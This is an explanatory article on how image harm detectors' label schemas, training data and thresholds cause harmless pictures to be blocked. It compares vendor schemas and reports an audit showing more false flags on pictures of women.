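# Image harm detectors: how labels and thresholds decide whose pictures are wrongly blocked

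## What an image harm detector does and what counts as over-filtering

An image harm detector is a computer model that scores how likely a picture is to belong to a harmful category, such as sexual content, violence or self-harm. Social platforms run detectors on the photographs people upload, and search engines use them to hide explicit results. Companies that make image generators run them on training data, users' written requests and the finished pictures. Many detectors have "NSFW" in their names, short for "not safe for work", the usual internet label for sexual or otherwise explicit material. Detectors block a good deal of harmful imagery, but they also block harmless pictures. People decide which ones, often without meaning to, when they choose the labels, the training examples, the score cutoff and what happens to flagged pictures.

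People cannot screen large image collections by eye. LAION-5B, a public collection of web images for training AI models, has 5.85 billion captioned pictures, according to *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024). Inspecting harmful pictures also damages annotators' mental health, according to research cited in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024).

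The more important reason is the harm a missed picture can do. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime to possess in most countries, and its circulation victimises the children in it again, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. Platforms can recognise known abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints, called hashes, against a list, but this works only for pictures that somebody has already verified. It misses new pictures, which are the most likely to show a child in ongoing danger, according to *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026). The same paper reports that in 2024 the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) received nearly 100 reports a day of financial sextortion, in which someone demands money by threatening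 to spread a victim's intimate images. Image generators make matters worse because offenders can now produce or alter abuse imagery without access to a victim, as OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* notes.

### From picture to action

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a woman eating lunch on a beach to a site that uses NSFW-CNN, one of three detectors that Leu and colleagues audited. Software first shrinks the photograph to 299 by 299 pixels, the input size for NSFW-CNN. The detector then scores it from 0 to 1 on each of five labels: porn, hentai, sexy, neutral and drawings. The photograph might get 0.05 for "porn", 0.60 for "sexy" and 0.30 for "neutral".

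So far nobody has decided anything. The decision comes from a threshold, the score above which the system flags a picture. If $C(I)$ is the score of image $I$ and $t$ is the threshold, the rule is

$$y(I) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C(I) > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where 1 means a flag. Leu and colleagues applied it to the "porn" score with a threshold of 0.7, so the lunch photograph would pass easily. An operator who watched the "sexy" score instead, with a threshold of 0.5, would flag the same photograph on the same scores.

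Commercial detectors work in much the same way. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free model that returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each label, plus one overall flag. Developers can use OpenAI's flags or set their own thresholds on the scores.

A flag has no effect until somebody attaches an action to it, so a false flag might waste a few seconds of a reviewer's time or lock somebody out of an account. The open image generator Stable Diffusion replaces a flagged picture with a black one. Organisations that want free access to OpenAI's newest CSAM detector must have a way to review flagged pictures and report them to NCMEC, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) by ROOST, which builds open-source safety software. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT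 Warnings* (2026) reports that when ChatGPT users try to find abusive material, OpenAI shows a warning, deletes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours, and may close the account for repeat violations.

Image generators can use several detectors. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists safety classifiers that screen the training data, a language model that checks each request before it reaches the generator, and a monitor that checks the text and any uploaded images, then checks the finished picture. A harmless request has to pass every check that applies to it. Training-data filtering is the least visible of these checks because users get no message when it removes a picture. It can also remove legal material. The video-generation company Runway says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it keeps both sexual content involving minors and sexual content involving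 adults out of its training data.

### How a detector arrives at a score

The earliest detectors followed rules that researchers wrote by hand. *Finding Naked People* (Fleck, Forsyth and Bregler, 1996) describes one based on skin colour, and *Naked People Skin Filter* (Fleck and Forsyth) explains its rules. Skin gets its colour from blood and melanin, so its hue lies between red and yellow and its colour is moderately saturated. It also has little texture. The program marks every pixel that fits this description, then widens the marked patches slightly to cover shiny highlights. If the patches fill at least 30 percent of the picture, a further stage looks for skin-coloured cylinders that join the way limbs do at a hip or shoulder. Wood, desert sand, certain foods and many other things are also skin-coloured. In a test reported in *Automatic Detection of Human Nudes* (Forsyth and Fleck, 1999),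 the full system detected nudes in 12 of 20 photographs from a stock-photo disc of desserts.

Developers can train an image classifier without writing a description of skin. They collect pictures, label each one, and adjust a neural network until its outputs match the labels. NSFW-CNN and NudeNet both work this way. According to Qu and colleagues, NudeNet's makers trained it on roughly 160,000 pictures that software had labelled automatically. The network will use any visual feature that separates the labelled groups, even one unrelated to sex. Outsiders often know little about the training pictures, and Leu and colleagues could not find out how many were used for NSFW-CNN. Such models are still widely used. ROOST reports 90.5 million monthly downloads for a single open model from the developer FalconsAI.

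A different route starts from CLIP, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP places pictures and texts in one numerical space, so that a program can measure how close a picture is to a phrase. It has two halves: one turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the halves together on 400 million images that they had collected from the internet along with accompanying text. At each step they took a batch of $N$ matching pairs, with $N$ equal to 32,768, and compared every image with every text. They then adjusted both halves to raise the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lower that of the $N^2 - N$ mismatched ones. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$, treated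 as arrows:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. After training, CLIP's vector for a photograph of a dog is close to its vector for the words "a photo of a dog", although nobody gave CLIP a category called "dog".

Detectors built on CLIP either measure how close an image is to a set of concepts or train a classifier on CLIP's numbers for the image. Stable Diffusion's safety checker compares each finished picture with a stored set of sexual concepts (17 according to Leu and colleagues, 20 according to Qu and colleagues) and blocks the picture if it is too close to any of them. This needs no further training, so nobody has to collect explicit photographs. LAION, the organisation behind LAION-5B, instead trained a small neural network on about 242,000 examples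 to turn CLIP's numbers for an image into a single score from 0 to 1. Both kinds of detector inherit whatever associations CLIP picked up from text on the web.

The newest type takes in a written policy along with the picture. It uses a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a detector of the same name that receives an image and rules covering seven kinds of risk, from nudity to brand misuse. It answers "false" if the image breaks no rules, or "true" with the category of the broken rule. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) presents a similar detector, SafeGuard-VL. Operators can change the rules by editing the text, without retraining the model. At least for text, this flexibility can come with weaker performance. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables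 developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI warned that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still outperform its own policy-reading model on complex risks.

### Counting the mistakes

Forsyth and Fleck published the counts from their 1999 test, so it is a convenient example for defining the usual measures. They ran the skin filter on 565 pictures of nudes and 4,289 other pictures, then added the stage that looks for joined limbs. The system was meant to find nudes, so "harmful" in this test means only "nude".

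| Setting | Nudes flagged, of 565 | Other pictures flagged, of 4,289 | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin colour only | 448 | 485 | 79% | 11% | 48% |
| Skin colour and body shape | 241 | 182 | 43% | 4% | 57% |

Recall is the share of harmful images that the detector flags, here 448 out of 565. The false positive rate is the share of harmless images that it flags, 485 out of 4,289. Precision is the share of flagged images that are harmful, 448 out of the 933 flags in the top row. When the detector checked for body shape as well as skin colour, it flagged 303 fewer ordinary pictures but missed 207 more nudes.

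Unlike recall and the false positive rate, precision depends on what people upload as well as on the detector. Nudes made up about 12 percent of the test pictures. On a service where they are much rarer, a detector with the same recall and false positive rate would have far lower precision. Forsyth and Fleck distrusted precision for this reason.

Researchers often combine recall and precision into one number called F1, their harmonic mean, where 1 is perfect. F1 scores show real progress in detection. *SingGuard* (2026) presents another policy-reading detector and reports an average F1 of 0.91 for its best version across six sets of test images, while the older LlamaGuard3-Vision averaged 0.47 and found almost no weapons. But F1 is a poor guide to over-filtering. In the table above, skin colour alone has an F1 of 0.60 and the combined system only 0.49, even though skin colour alone flags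 more than two and a half times as many ordinary pictures.

Published figures for working detectors tend to be partial in this way. OpenAI estimated that the CSAM detector it released in November 2026 would flag 48 percent fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, Newsroom America reports. That would nearly double precision. Reviewers at fal, an early partner, confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which is a precision figure. Another partner, SafetyKit, found that the detector caught 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations, which is recall. None of these figures is a false positive rate. Even so, OpenAI has released more than is normal in child safety, where platforms have relied on very few detectors whose makers published little about them. François and colleagues write that without error rates, safety teams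 set their thresholds wrongly, and some stop using the tools altogether.

Leu and colleagues tested detectors only on pictures they took to be safe, partly because possessing explicit test images raises ethical problems. Their audit could therefore measure false positives but not recall. They caution that a low false positive rate is not in itself a good result, since a detector that never flags anything has a rate of zero.

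### Why detectors block harmless pictures

Over-filtering means blocking, hiding or removing images that the stated rules allow, or that a reasonable rule would allow. A complaint about over-filtering can therefore mean either that the system broke its own rules or that the rules themselves are bad.

A detector may block a picture because its operator's policy forbids it. Song and colleagues contrast a policy that permits nudity in medical or educational contexts with a strict family-safe policy that blocks it everywhere. A detector that blocks a clinical photograph from a medical textbook under the family-safe policy is doing what its operator asked, even though the other policy would allow the picture. Error rates computed from the family-safe policy won't count that block as a mistake, so anyone who objects has to ask the people who wrote the policy to change it.

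The detector may misread the picture. Leu and colleagues found that the Stable Diffusion safety checker flagged photographs of sausages, bananas and donuts. When they mapped which parts of each image drove the result, the donut's hole stood out. They suspect that some of the checker's stored concepts correspond to similar shapes. The other two detectors in the audit flagged none of the food-only pictures, so the problem was specific to this detector.

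A low threshold can also cause over-filtering. The 1990s skin filter usually recognised the skin in a face correctly, and most portraits passed only because the face covered too little of the frame. Close-ups were flagged because skin filled more than 30 percent of the picture. In Forsyth and Fleck's test, the skin filter flagged 8 of 58 pictures of faces and clothed people. Raising the threshold to 50 percent would clear a portrait in which skin fills 40 percent of the frame, but it would also clear every nude with no more skin than that.

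To tell these apart in practice, a person can apply the written rule to the picture. If that person would remove it too, the rule is responsible. If not, the score helps show whether the detector or the threshold is at fault. A donut that scores 0.98 will stay blocked at almost any threshold an operator would choose, so the detector needs retraining, while a beach photograph that scores 0.71 against a threshold of 0.70 is mostly a threshold problem. Cases between those two are harder to assign, since a low threshold turns a slight misreading into a block. A person whose picture was removed usually sees neither the score nor the threshold.

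The cause of over-filtering matters because the remedies have different drawbacks. Raising a threshold never finds more harmful pictures and usually finds fewer. Retraining doesn't necessarily have this drawback. OpenAI estimated that its new CSAM detector would produce roughly half as many flags while finding about the same number of abusive images.

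## The list of labels: what a detector is told to look for

A detector's label schema is the list of answers it can give, together with their definitions. Better training can stop a detector from flagging donuts, but it can't make the detector report breastfeeding if "breastfeeding" isn't on the list. Someone has to write the schema before anyone can sort the training pictures, and a business that buys detection as a service starts with the seller's schema.

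### What the main schemas contain

Google sells a detector called SafeSearch, which rates every picture on five labels: adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy. Each rating is one of five steps from "very unlikely" to "very likely", rather than a number, as Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* shows. The adult label can cover nudity, pornographic pictures or cartoons, and sexual activity, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision V1 API*.

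Microsoft's Azure Vision gives each picture separate scores for adult, racy and gory content. "Racy" is an industry term, which Microsoft defines as sexually suggestive and often less explicit than adult content. This definition is vague because people disagree about what is suggestive. In The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), Abeba Birhane, who studies image datasets, argues that what counts as racy differs from culture to culture and can't have one uncontested definition.

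A small test in the same article suggests what Microsoft's detector had learned to count as racy. Gianluca Mauro, a co-author, posed bare-chested in long trousers and got a racy score below 22 percent. The score rose to 97 percent when he put on a bra, and was 99 percent when the bra was next to him instead. Photographs of one man are weak evidence about a whole detector, but the score rose when he covered more of his chest, which is hard to reconcile with a label about how much a picture reveals.

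Amazon's detector, Rekognition, has a far longer list. An older version grouped swimwear, underwear, bare-chested men, revealing clothes and more under a single "Suggestive" category. In version 7, Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2024), added 26 labels and a third level of detail, and the detector began to recognise animated and illustrated content. "Suggestive" was split into "Swimwear or Underwear" and "Non-Explicit Nudity of Intimate parts and Kissing", according to AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response*. A customer can now allow swimsuits and still block partial nudity, but the second category oddly combines kissing on the lips with implied nudity.

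Microsoft's other service, Azure AI Content Safety, has only four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It rates each picture 0, 2, 4 or 6 for severity in each category, whereas an older Microsoft product gave a yes or no. Microsoft's *Harm categories* gives examples for every level. On the sexual scale, "non-sexual nudity" is at the bottom, along with hugging. Fashion modelling, "racy display" and nudity in artwork are one level up, and pole dancing is one level above those. Taken literally, this ranks a painting of a nude as more sexual than a photograph of a naked person in a non-sexual setting.

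OpenAI's free moderation model has 13 labels, but only six work on images, and only one of those six concerns nudity or sex. OpenAI defines that label, "sexual", by purpose. It covers content meant to arouse sexual excitement or promote sexual services, and excludes sex education and wellness. The model has no milder label for suggestive pictures. Judging purpose from a photograph alone is difficult, and the accuracy figures OpenAI gives for each label alongside these definitions are for text only.

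NudeNet, the open detector, instead lists body parts. It draws a box around each part it finds and leaves the operator to decide which ones matter. NudeNet's *Lightweight Nudity Detection* sets out 18 labels, including exposed and covered female breasts, exposed male breasts, bellies, feet and armpits. An older version of the documentation went beyond anatomy and defined a covered female breast as "Provocative, but covered". The current list still has labels for covered female breasts and genitals but none for the male equivalents.

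Two specialist vendors publish much fuller definitions. Hive's *Visual Moderation* describes two broad labels, "NSFW" and "suggestive", and many narrower ones, some as specific as miniskirts and sports bras. Sightengine's *Nudity Detection* describes 29 labels, seven of which form a scale from "sexual activity" to "none".

| Detector | Middle category for suggestive images | Separate labels for female and male chests | Breastfeeding, medical care, sport or art |
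|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud SafeSearch | Racy | No | Medical |
| AWS Rekognition, version 7 | Two categories | Yes | None, though it marks illustrations |
| Microsoft Azure Vision | Racy | No | None |
| Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety | Second of four severity levels | No | No labels, but art and sexual wellness appear as examples |
| OpenAI moderation model | None | No | No labels, but the definition excludes sex education and wellness |
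| NudeNet | None, only body parts | Yes | None |
| Hive | Suggestive | Yes | Sports bras and exercise clothes; one label that leaves out art and medical diagrams |
| Sightengine | Three levels | Yes | Art |

None of the eight has a label for breastfeeding. SafeSearch has the only medical label, and it isn't clear that Google meant it to protect any pictures from being blocked. A Google Cloud introduction to the service lists "medical" among four "inappropriate content types", next to adult content and violence. A health charity could use the label to let a clinical photograph through despite a high adult rating, while a children's site could use it to hide pictures of surgery.

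### When the label depends on sex

Rekognition puts "Exposed Female Nipple" under "Explicit" and "Exposed Male Nipple" under "Non-Explicit Nudity". Hive classifies a visible female nipple as NSFW and a shirtless man as suggestive. Sightengine puts bare female breasts in a class called "erotica", two levels above its class for bare-chested men indoors.

To choose between its two nipple labels for a photograph of someone bare to the waist, Rekognition has to distinguish female from male. The nipple itself gives little help, so the detector must rely on other cues, such as the shape of the chest, the face, the hair or the clothes. Training on examples sorted by sex is enough to teach it these cues, without a separate step to classify sex. If it gets the person's sex wrong, it also misjudges how explicit the picture is. A man with long hair and a full chest could get the explicit label, and a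 flat-chested woman could get the milder one.

For some people neither label is right. In January 2023 the Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions for Facebook's owner Meta, ruled on two posts by a US couple who identify as transgender and non-binary. The posts showed the couple bare-chested with their nipples covered, and asked for donations towards surgery to create a flatter chest. Meta had removed them under its rule on sexual solicitation, but the Board also criticised its nudity rule for relying on "a binary view of gender". Sightengine's *Towards a fine-grained and contextual approach to Nudity Moderation* (2023) describes the decision, then defends the company's own schema, arguing that most images of bare female breasts are erotic and that this is less true of male chests. Sightengine also calls the distinction "questionable" and says customers can treat both the same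 way.

This defence is partly right. If most of the bare female breasts on a site are in pornography, a detector with a label for them will find a lot of pornography. Many platforms also have rules that depend on sex, and they need labels that match. Meta bans uncovered female nipples except in some contexts, including breastfeeding and health, so a detector that couldn't tell a female chest from a male one would be little use for enforcing this rule. But the schemas have no labels for Meta's exceptions, which are the cases where a bare breast is a poor sign of pornography.

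Whether customers can undo the distinction between male and female chests depends on how finely the seller has divided the labels. Rekognition has an "Exposed Female Nipple" label, which a customer can treat the same way as its male counterpart. Sightengine has a separate label for male chests, with three grades of exposure, but its "erotica" class covers bare female breasts, bare buttocks and the pubic region together. A site that wanted to allow topless women would have to allow everything else in that class too, or find another way to separate the images.

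Amazon told The Guardian that Rekognition labels what it finds and doesn't determine whether the content is appropriate. That is true of the narrowest labels but less convincing for a category named "Explicit", because some customers filter on the top-level names alone, and AWS provides a conversion table for these customers. If they block "Explicit" and allow everything else, their filter will block a photo of a nursing mother whose nipple shows but allow one of a shirtless man.

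### When the right label is missing

Whether a picture with no label of its own ends up under a wrong one depends partly on how the detector scores it. Some detectors divide a fixed total among their labels. The five scores of NSFW-CNN, the detector in the beach-lunch example, add up to 1, so it has to divide that total among porn, hentai, sexy, neutral and drawings even for a breastfeeding photograph. "Neutral" would be the sensible label, but if the training pictures under "neutral" include few bare breasts and those under "porn" include thousands, the photograph will probably score as porn. Other detectors score each label independently, so a breastfeeding photograph could score low on all of them. Whether it does depends on how broadly the seller has defined the labels.

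Three pictures show how much the definitions matter. The first shows a mother breastfeeding with part of her areola visible. The second shows a woman in a one-piece racing suit beside a pool. The third shows a woman facing the camera, bare to the waist, with healed scars where both breasts and nipples were removed because of cancer. The table lists the labels that could apply to each picture if a detector followed its written definitions perfectly.

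| Picture | Hive | Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breastfeeding | NSFW, female nudity, breast | Sexual, level 0 (non-sexual nudity) | None |
| Swimmer | Suggestive, female swimwear | Sexual, level 0 (non-sexual pose or activity) | None |
| Mastectomy scars | Suggestive | Sexual, level 0 (non-sexual nudity) | Possibly violence |

Hive's "female nudity" label covers any visible female nipple or areola, and its NSFW label includes everything under "female nudity". The breastfeeding picture is therefore NSFW under Hive's definitions, and an audit using them would count a flag as correct. Under Microsoft's definitions, the same flag would be a false positive because non-sexual nudity belongs at level 0.

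It is unclear which labels apply to the mastectomy picture. Hive's "breast" label excludes breasts with no nipple or areola, and its "female nudity" label requires a visible nipple, buttock or genital area. But its "suggestive" label includes the chest area and breasts without visible nipples. If the detector classified her as a man, the picture would count as showing a shirtless man, which is also suggestive. OpenAI's "sexual" label shouldn't apply, since nobody took the picture to arouse. But its "violence" label covers images that depict physical injury, which, read literally, might include a surgical scar.

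Hive's schema puts the picture of the swimmer in its middle category, suggestive, because she is wearing a swimsuit, whatever she is doing. That label doesn't affect the picture on a site that blocks only NSFW pictures, but a site that hides suggestive pictures from search results will hide this one unless it makes an exception for swimwear.

Labels for sports clothes are less consistent. Hive has a label for sports bras, which it describes as acceptable to wear in public, but it also includes them in its "female underwear" label and counts everything under that label as suggestive. It classes leggings and yoga pants as clean. Sightengine excludes sports bras from its lingerie label. Hive could therefore flag a photograph of a runner in a sports bra as suggestive when Sightengine would not, even if both detectors worked perfectly.

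Definitions based on purpose work best in this exercise, since neither Microsoft's nor OpenAI's would treat the nursing mother as sexual. They are also harder to apply than a rule about visible areolas, because whether nudity is sexual depends on the pose, the setting and sometimes the caption. Detectors can fall well short of their definitions, as The Guardian found when it ran a photograph of a breast examination through three companies' services.

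### When suggestive and explicit become one score

People who use a detector can merge its labels even when the list is fixed. NSFW-CNN belongs to a family of open detectors that share the same five labels, one of which, "hentai", covers sexually explicit drawings in a Japanese comic style. Two groups of researchers have turned the five label scores into a single judgement in very different ways.

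Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, examined ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 classes that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers. They gave each picture $I$ an NSFW score by adding three of the five:

$$s(I) = p_{\text{hentai}}(I) + p_{\text{porn}}(I) + p_{\text{sexy}}(I)$$

Since the five scores add up to 1, this equals 1 minus the scores for "neutral" and "drawings". They then averaged $s$ within each class. Two-piece swimsuits averaged 0.859 and two classes of one-piece swimsuit averaged 0.802 and 0.769, followed by miniskirts at 0.62 and bras at 0.61.

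Leu and colleagues, by contrast, applied their 0.7 threshold to the "porn" score alone. A bikini photograph might score 0.80 for sexy, 0.06 for porn, 0.01 for hentai, 0.11 for neutral and 0.02 for drawings. A 0.7 threshold would flag it if applied to the sum of the sexy, porn and hentai scores, which is 0.87, but not if applied to the porn score alone.

The two studies used different versions of the detector. Leu and colleagues list theirs as the one Prabhu and Birhane had used, and the labels match. But Prabhu and Birhane name a version built on MobileNet-V2, a small network designed to run on phones, while Leu and colleagues used one built on InceptionV3. The two versions could score the same photograph differently. The studies also used different collections of pictures, so 0.859 isn't comparable with the false positive rates that Leu and colleagues report. An average of the sum also doesn't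 show how many swimsuit pictures would have passed 0.7 on "porn" alone, because "sexy" could account for nearly all of the sum or for much less.

The effect of the two rules can still be compared on any one version of the detector. The sum is never smaller than the porn score, so at the same threshold it flags every picture that the porn rule flags, and usually more. The published average even gives a minimum. No picture can score above 1, so if a share $f$ of the two-piece swimsuit pictures scored above 0.7, the average can be at most

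$$f \times 1 + (1 - f) \times 0.7$$

For that to reach 0.859, $f$ must be at least 0.53, so more than half of the pictures in the class would be flagged. The true share is probably much higher.

Prabhu and Birhane used the scores to decide where to look by hand for voyeuristic beach photographs, upskirt pictures and pornography, much of it taken without consent. They weren't proposing to delete all of those pictures. A covert photograph of a woman in a bikini might score very low on "porn", so it made sense to search broadly. They confirmed 62 such pictures in the five classes with the high averages. If those classes are of average size, they hold about 6,000 pictures between them, so roughly one in a hundred was confirmed, although the search may have missed some. A person checking each candidate would spend some time on the other 99, but an automatic filter with the same rule would remove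 most of the swimsuit pictures.

The porn rule also has gaps. It ignores the "hentai" score, so an explicit cartoon that gets 0.90 for hentai and 0.05 for porn passes. It also misses a photograph that gets 0.45 for porn and 0.45 for sexy, though the sum of 0.90 suggests that the picture should be reviewed. An operator could sum the "porn" and "hentai" scores and leave out "sexy", which would catch the cartoon and still let the bikini picture through, but would again miss the photograph with evenly divided scores.

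### The case for a short list

Some companies still sell detectors with a single label for sexual content, and short lists do have advantages. Each extra label needs a definition, training examples and annotators who can apply it, all of which cost money. Hive, for example, has to decide whether a corset counts as a bodysuit and whether a bra strap counts as a bra, and someone must then teach annotators the answers.

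Annotators also agree more often on broad labels, partly because two people who choose the same narrow label for a picture must also agree on the broad label that contains it. Two people who disagree over whether a neckline is "revealing" or "very revealing" may still both call it suggestive. Merging labels can therefore raise the share of pictures on which annotators agree, but never lower it. Higher agreement doesn't prove that the broad label is better, since annotators with only one label to choose from would always agree. But a detector that learns from consistent answers is more likely to be consistent itself, and a company that only needs to keep pornography off its site may gain nothing from distinguishing necklines. Hive notes that many customers don't use its narrower labels individually.

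Customers can also write rules that combine labels. In Hive's example, a site that accepts swimwear allows a picture that scores above 0.9 for both "suggestive" and "female swimwear", and flags any other picture that scores above 0.9 for "suggestive". A bikini photograph that scores 0.95 for "suggestive" would be allowed if it also scored 0.95 for "female swimwear", but flagged if it scored 0.85. Hive's "suggestive" label also includes grabbing someone's breasts over clothing, so the swimwear exception could allow a picture of a man groping a woman in a bikini unless another rule flags it.

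Sightengine also labels the setting, so a site can accept bikinis by the sea or a pool and block them in a bedroom. This helps swimmers but not nursing mothers, whose photos could be taken anywhere.

Rules like these can combine labels but can't divide them. A customer can build a broader category from "female swimwear" and "female underwear", but can't tell from a single "sexual" score which pictures were swimwear. AWS argues against detectors that offer only broad categories such as violence because they don't give customers enough information to write detailed rules. AWS is right about this, though the argument also helps it sell its longer list. That list still has no label for breastfeeding, so a customer who wants to keep those pictures from being blocked has nothing to build the rule from.

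One solution is to let customers add their own categories. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists a preview feature for doing this with text and images. Microsoft presents it as a way to catch new kinds of harmful content, so a site that wanted to use it to allow breastfeeding images would have to add breastfeeding as a category to detect, then write its own rule to let the matches through.

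## What detectors respond to: tests by gender and age

A label list limits what a detector can report, but the training pictures determine which visual features raise its scores. Training adjusts the network's weights, which set how much each feature counts, without specifying why a picture is explicit. The network can therefore give weight to a learned cue, a feature that merely tends to accompany explicit content.

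A detector could easily learn to treat a woman's face as a sign that a picture is explicit. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 explicit photographs and 1,000 ordinary ones, and women's faces appear in 900 of the explicit photographs and 300 of the ordinary ones. A program that looked only for women's faces would sort 1,600 of the 2,000 correctly. Giving weight to women's faces therefore reduces errors during training, even though a face doesn't make a picture explicit.

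The cue then adds to whatever else is in the picture. A very simple detector might compute

$$z = -4 + 2 \times \text{bare shoulders} + 3 \times \text{woman's face}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. A man with bare shoulders scores 0.12, and a woman with covered shoulders scores 0.27. A woman with bare shoulders scores 0.73, which is above a threshold of 0.7. Real networks have millions of weights and no named features, so researchers can't find a cue like this by reading a formula. They have to test for it.

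Some collections of online images contain the imbalance from which a detector would learn this cue. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) examined pictures from CivitAI, a site where people share image generators and their output. About 85 percent of the pictures of women had a rating other than the safest, compared with 74 percent of the pictures of men.

### Where the examples and labels come from

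The makers of NSFW-CNN, the detector with five labels, gathered their pictures with a scraper, a program that automatically downloads images from the web. *LAION-5B* (2022) reports that LAION gathered about 682,000 pictures in the same five classes for an early version of its detector: 369,507 neutral, 207,969 porn, 39,026 drawings, 37,914 sexy and 28,134 hentai. To get a yes-or-no answer, LAION counted "porn", "hentai" and "sexy" as NSFW. This early version caught 96 percent of the NSFW pictures and wrongly flagged 8 percent of the safe ones. An overall rate like that can hide a large difference between pictures of women and pictures of men.

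Harm labels depend partly on who assigns them. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, introduced DIVE, a dataset in which 637 people judged 1,000 generated images alongside the text prompts that produced them. The raters came from 30 groups of similar size, defined by two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 images on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they found the image and once for how harmful they thought others would find it. Agreement between raters was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers had chosen images that divided earlier raters, so agreement on ordinary photographs would probably be higher.

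Differences between the groups were small. The probability that a randomly chosen woman gave a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The largest ethnic difference was between Black and White raters, at 0.57, while the comparison between the youngest and oldest raters gave 0.503. Women agreed with one another only 1.04 times as much as they agreed with everyone else, so hiring more women to label pictures would not produce a consistent "female" standard.

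A more varied group of annotators might not reduce over-filtering either. When Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters, women flagged more images than men did for sexual content, for violence and for bias. An earlier study, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), found that raters from varied backgrounds flagged images showing social biases that "expert" raters had called safe. A varied group may notice harms that others miss, but a detector trained on its answers could flag more pictures.

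In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analysed 5,372 comments from the DIVE raters. The comments help explain why it can be hard to choose a single label for a picture. For a generated picture of a secretary sitting on a table, 19 raters gave sexual content as a reason for concern and 18 gave stereotyping. Some objected that the picture played on the idea of secretaries as sexualised women. A training set with only a "sexual" label would record the concern about sexual content but leave out the stereotyping. Raters also marked pictures as harmful because of distorted faces or a mismatch with the prompt, which have little to do with the categories a detector is supposed to learn.

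### An audit of three detectors

Leu and colleagues tested whether detectors make more mistakes on some groups of people than on others. They used NSFW-CNN, LAION's detector (which they call CLIP-classifier) and the Stable Diffusion safety checker (which they call CLIP-distance), all as released. They applied a 0.7 threshold to NSFW-CNN's "porn" score and to the single score from LAION's detector, and kept the Stable Diffusion checker's preset limit.

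The photographs of people came from two collections. Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) contains about 3.3 million captioned images from the web, and its makers had already filtered out pornography. For *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) hired online workers to label the people in 18,889 of these images. Three workers judged each person's gender, age and skin tone from appearance. MSCOCO, a Microsoft collection, had similar labels for gender and skin tone but not for age.

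Leu and colleagues kept only pictures in which everyone had the same perceived gender. That left 4,037 pictures of women and 7,069 of men in GCC, and 3,611 of women and 8,017 of men in MSCOCO. As a control, they used 11,685 pictures from PASS, a collection of pictures without people. They treated every picture as harmless, so every flag counted as a false positive.

| Detector | Control | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
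|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 0.09% | 1.25% | 0.21% | 0.83% | 0.24% |
| LAION's detector | 0.01% | 18.53% | 0.66% | 5.12% | 0.80% |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 1.12% | 5.55% | 4.11% | 1.25% | 1.23% |

LAION's detector had by far the largest gender gap. It flagged women about 28 times as often as men in GCC and six times as often in MSCOCO, yet it flagged only one picture in the control set. NSFW-CNN also flagged women several times as often as men, but it flagged few people of either gender. The Stable Diffusion checker had a small gap in GCC and essentially none in MSCOCO. The same audit found more false flags for people with lighter skin, though those gaps were mostly smaller.

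Some of the paper's figures don't match its counts. It gives NSFW-CNN's control rate as 0.397 percent, but 10 flagged pictures out of 11,685 is 0.09 percent, so this report uses 0.09. The GCC rates for LAION's detector imply about 795 flagged pictures, while the paper reports 834. Even if the other 39 all showed men, the rate for men would rise only to 1.2 percent.

Most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sport or posing for a camera. Many of the few flagged men had features that people associate with femininity or gender nonconformity. This is consistent with the detectors having learned to respond to signs of femininity, but it is weaker evidence than the rates because Leu and colleagues don't give a count.

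### Results by age

Only the GCC pictures had age labels. The number of pictures in each age group is in brackets.

| Detector | 0–14 (745) | 15–29 (2,535) | 30–64 (2,980) | 65 and over (223) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.07% | 0.91% | 0.37% | 0% |
| LAION's detector | 1.21% | 12.31% | 3.52% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 9.13% | 6.79% | 3.99% | 5.83% |

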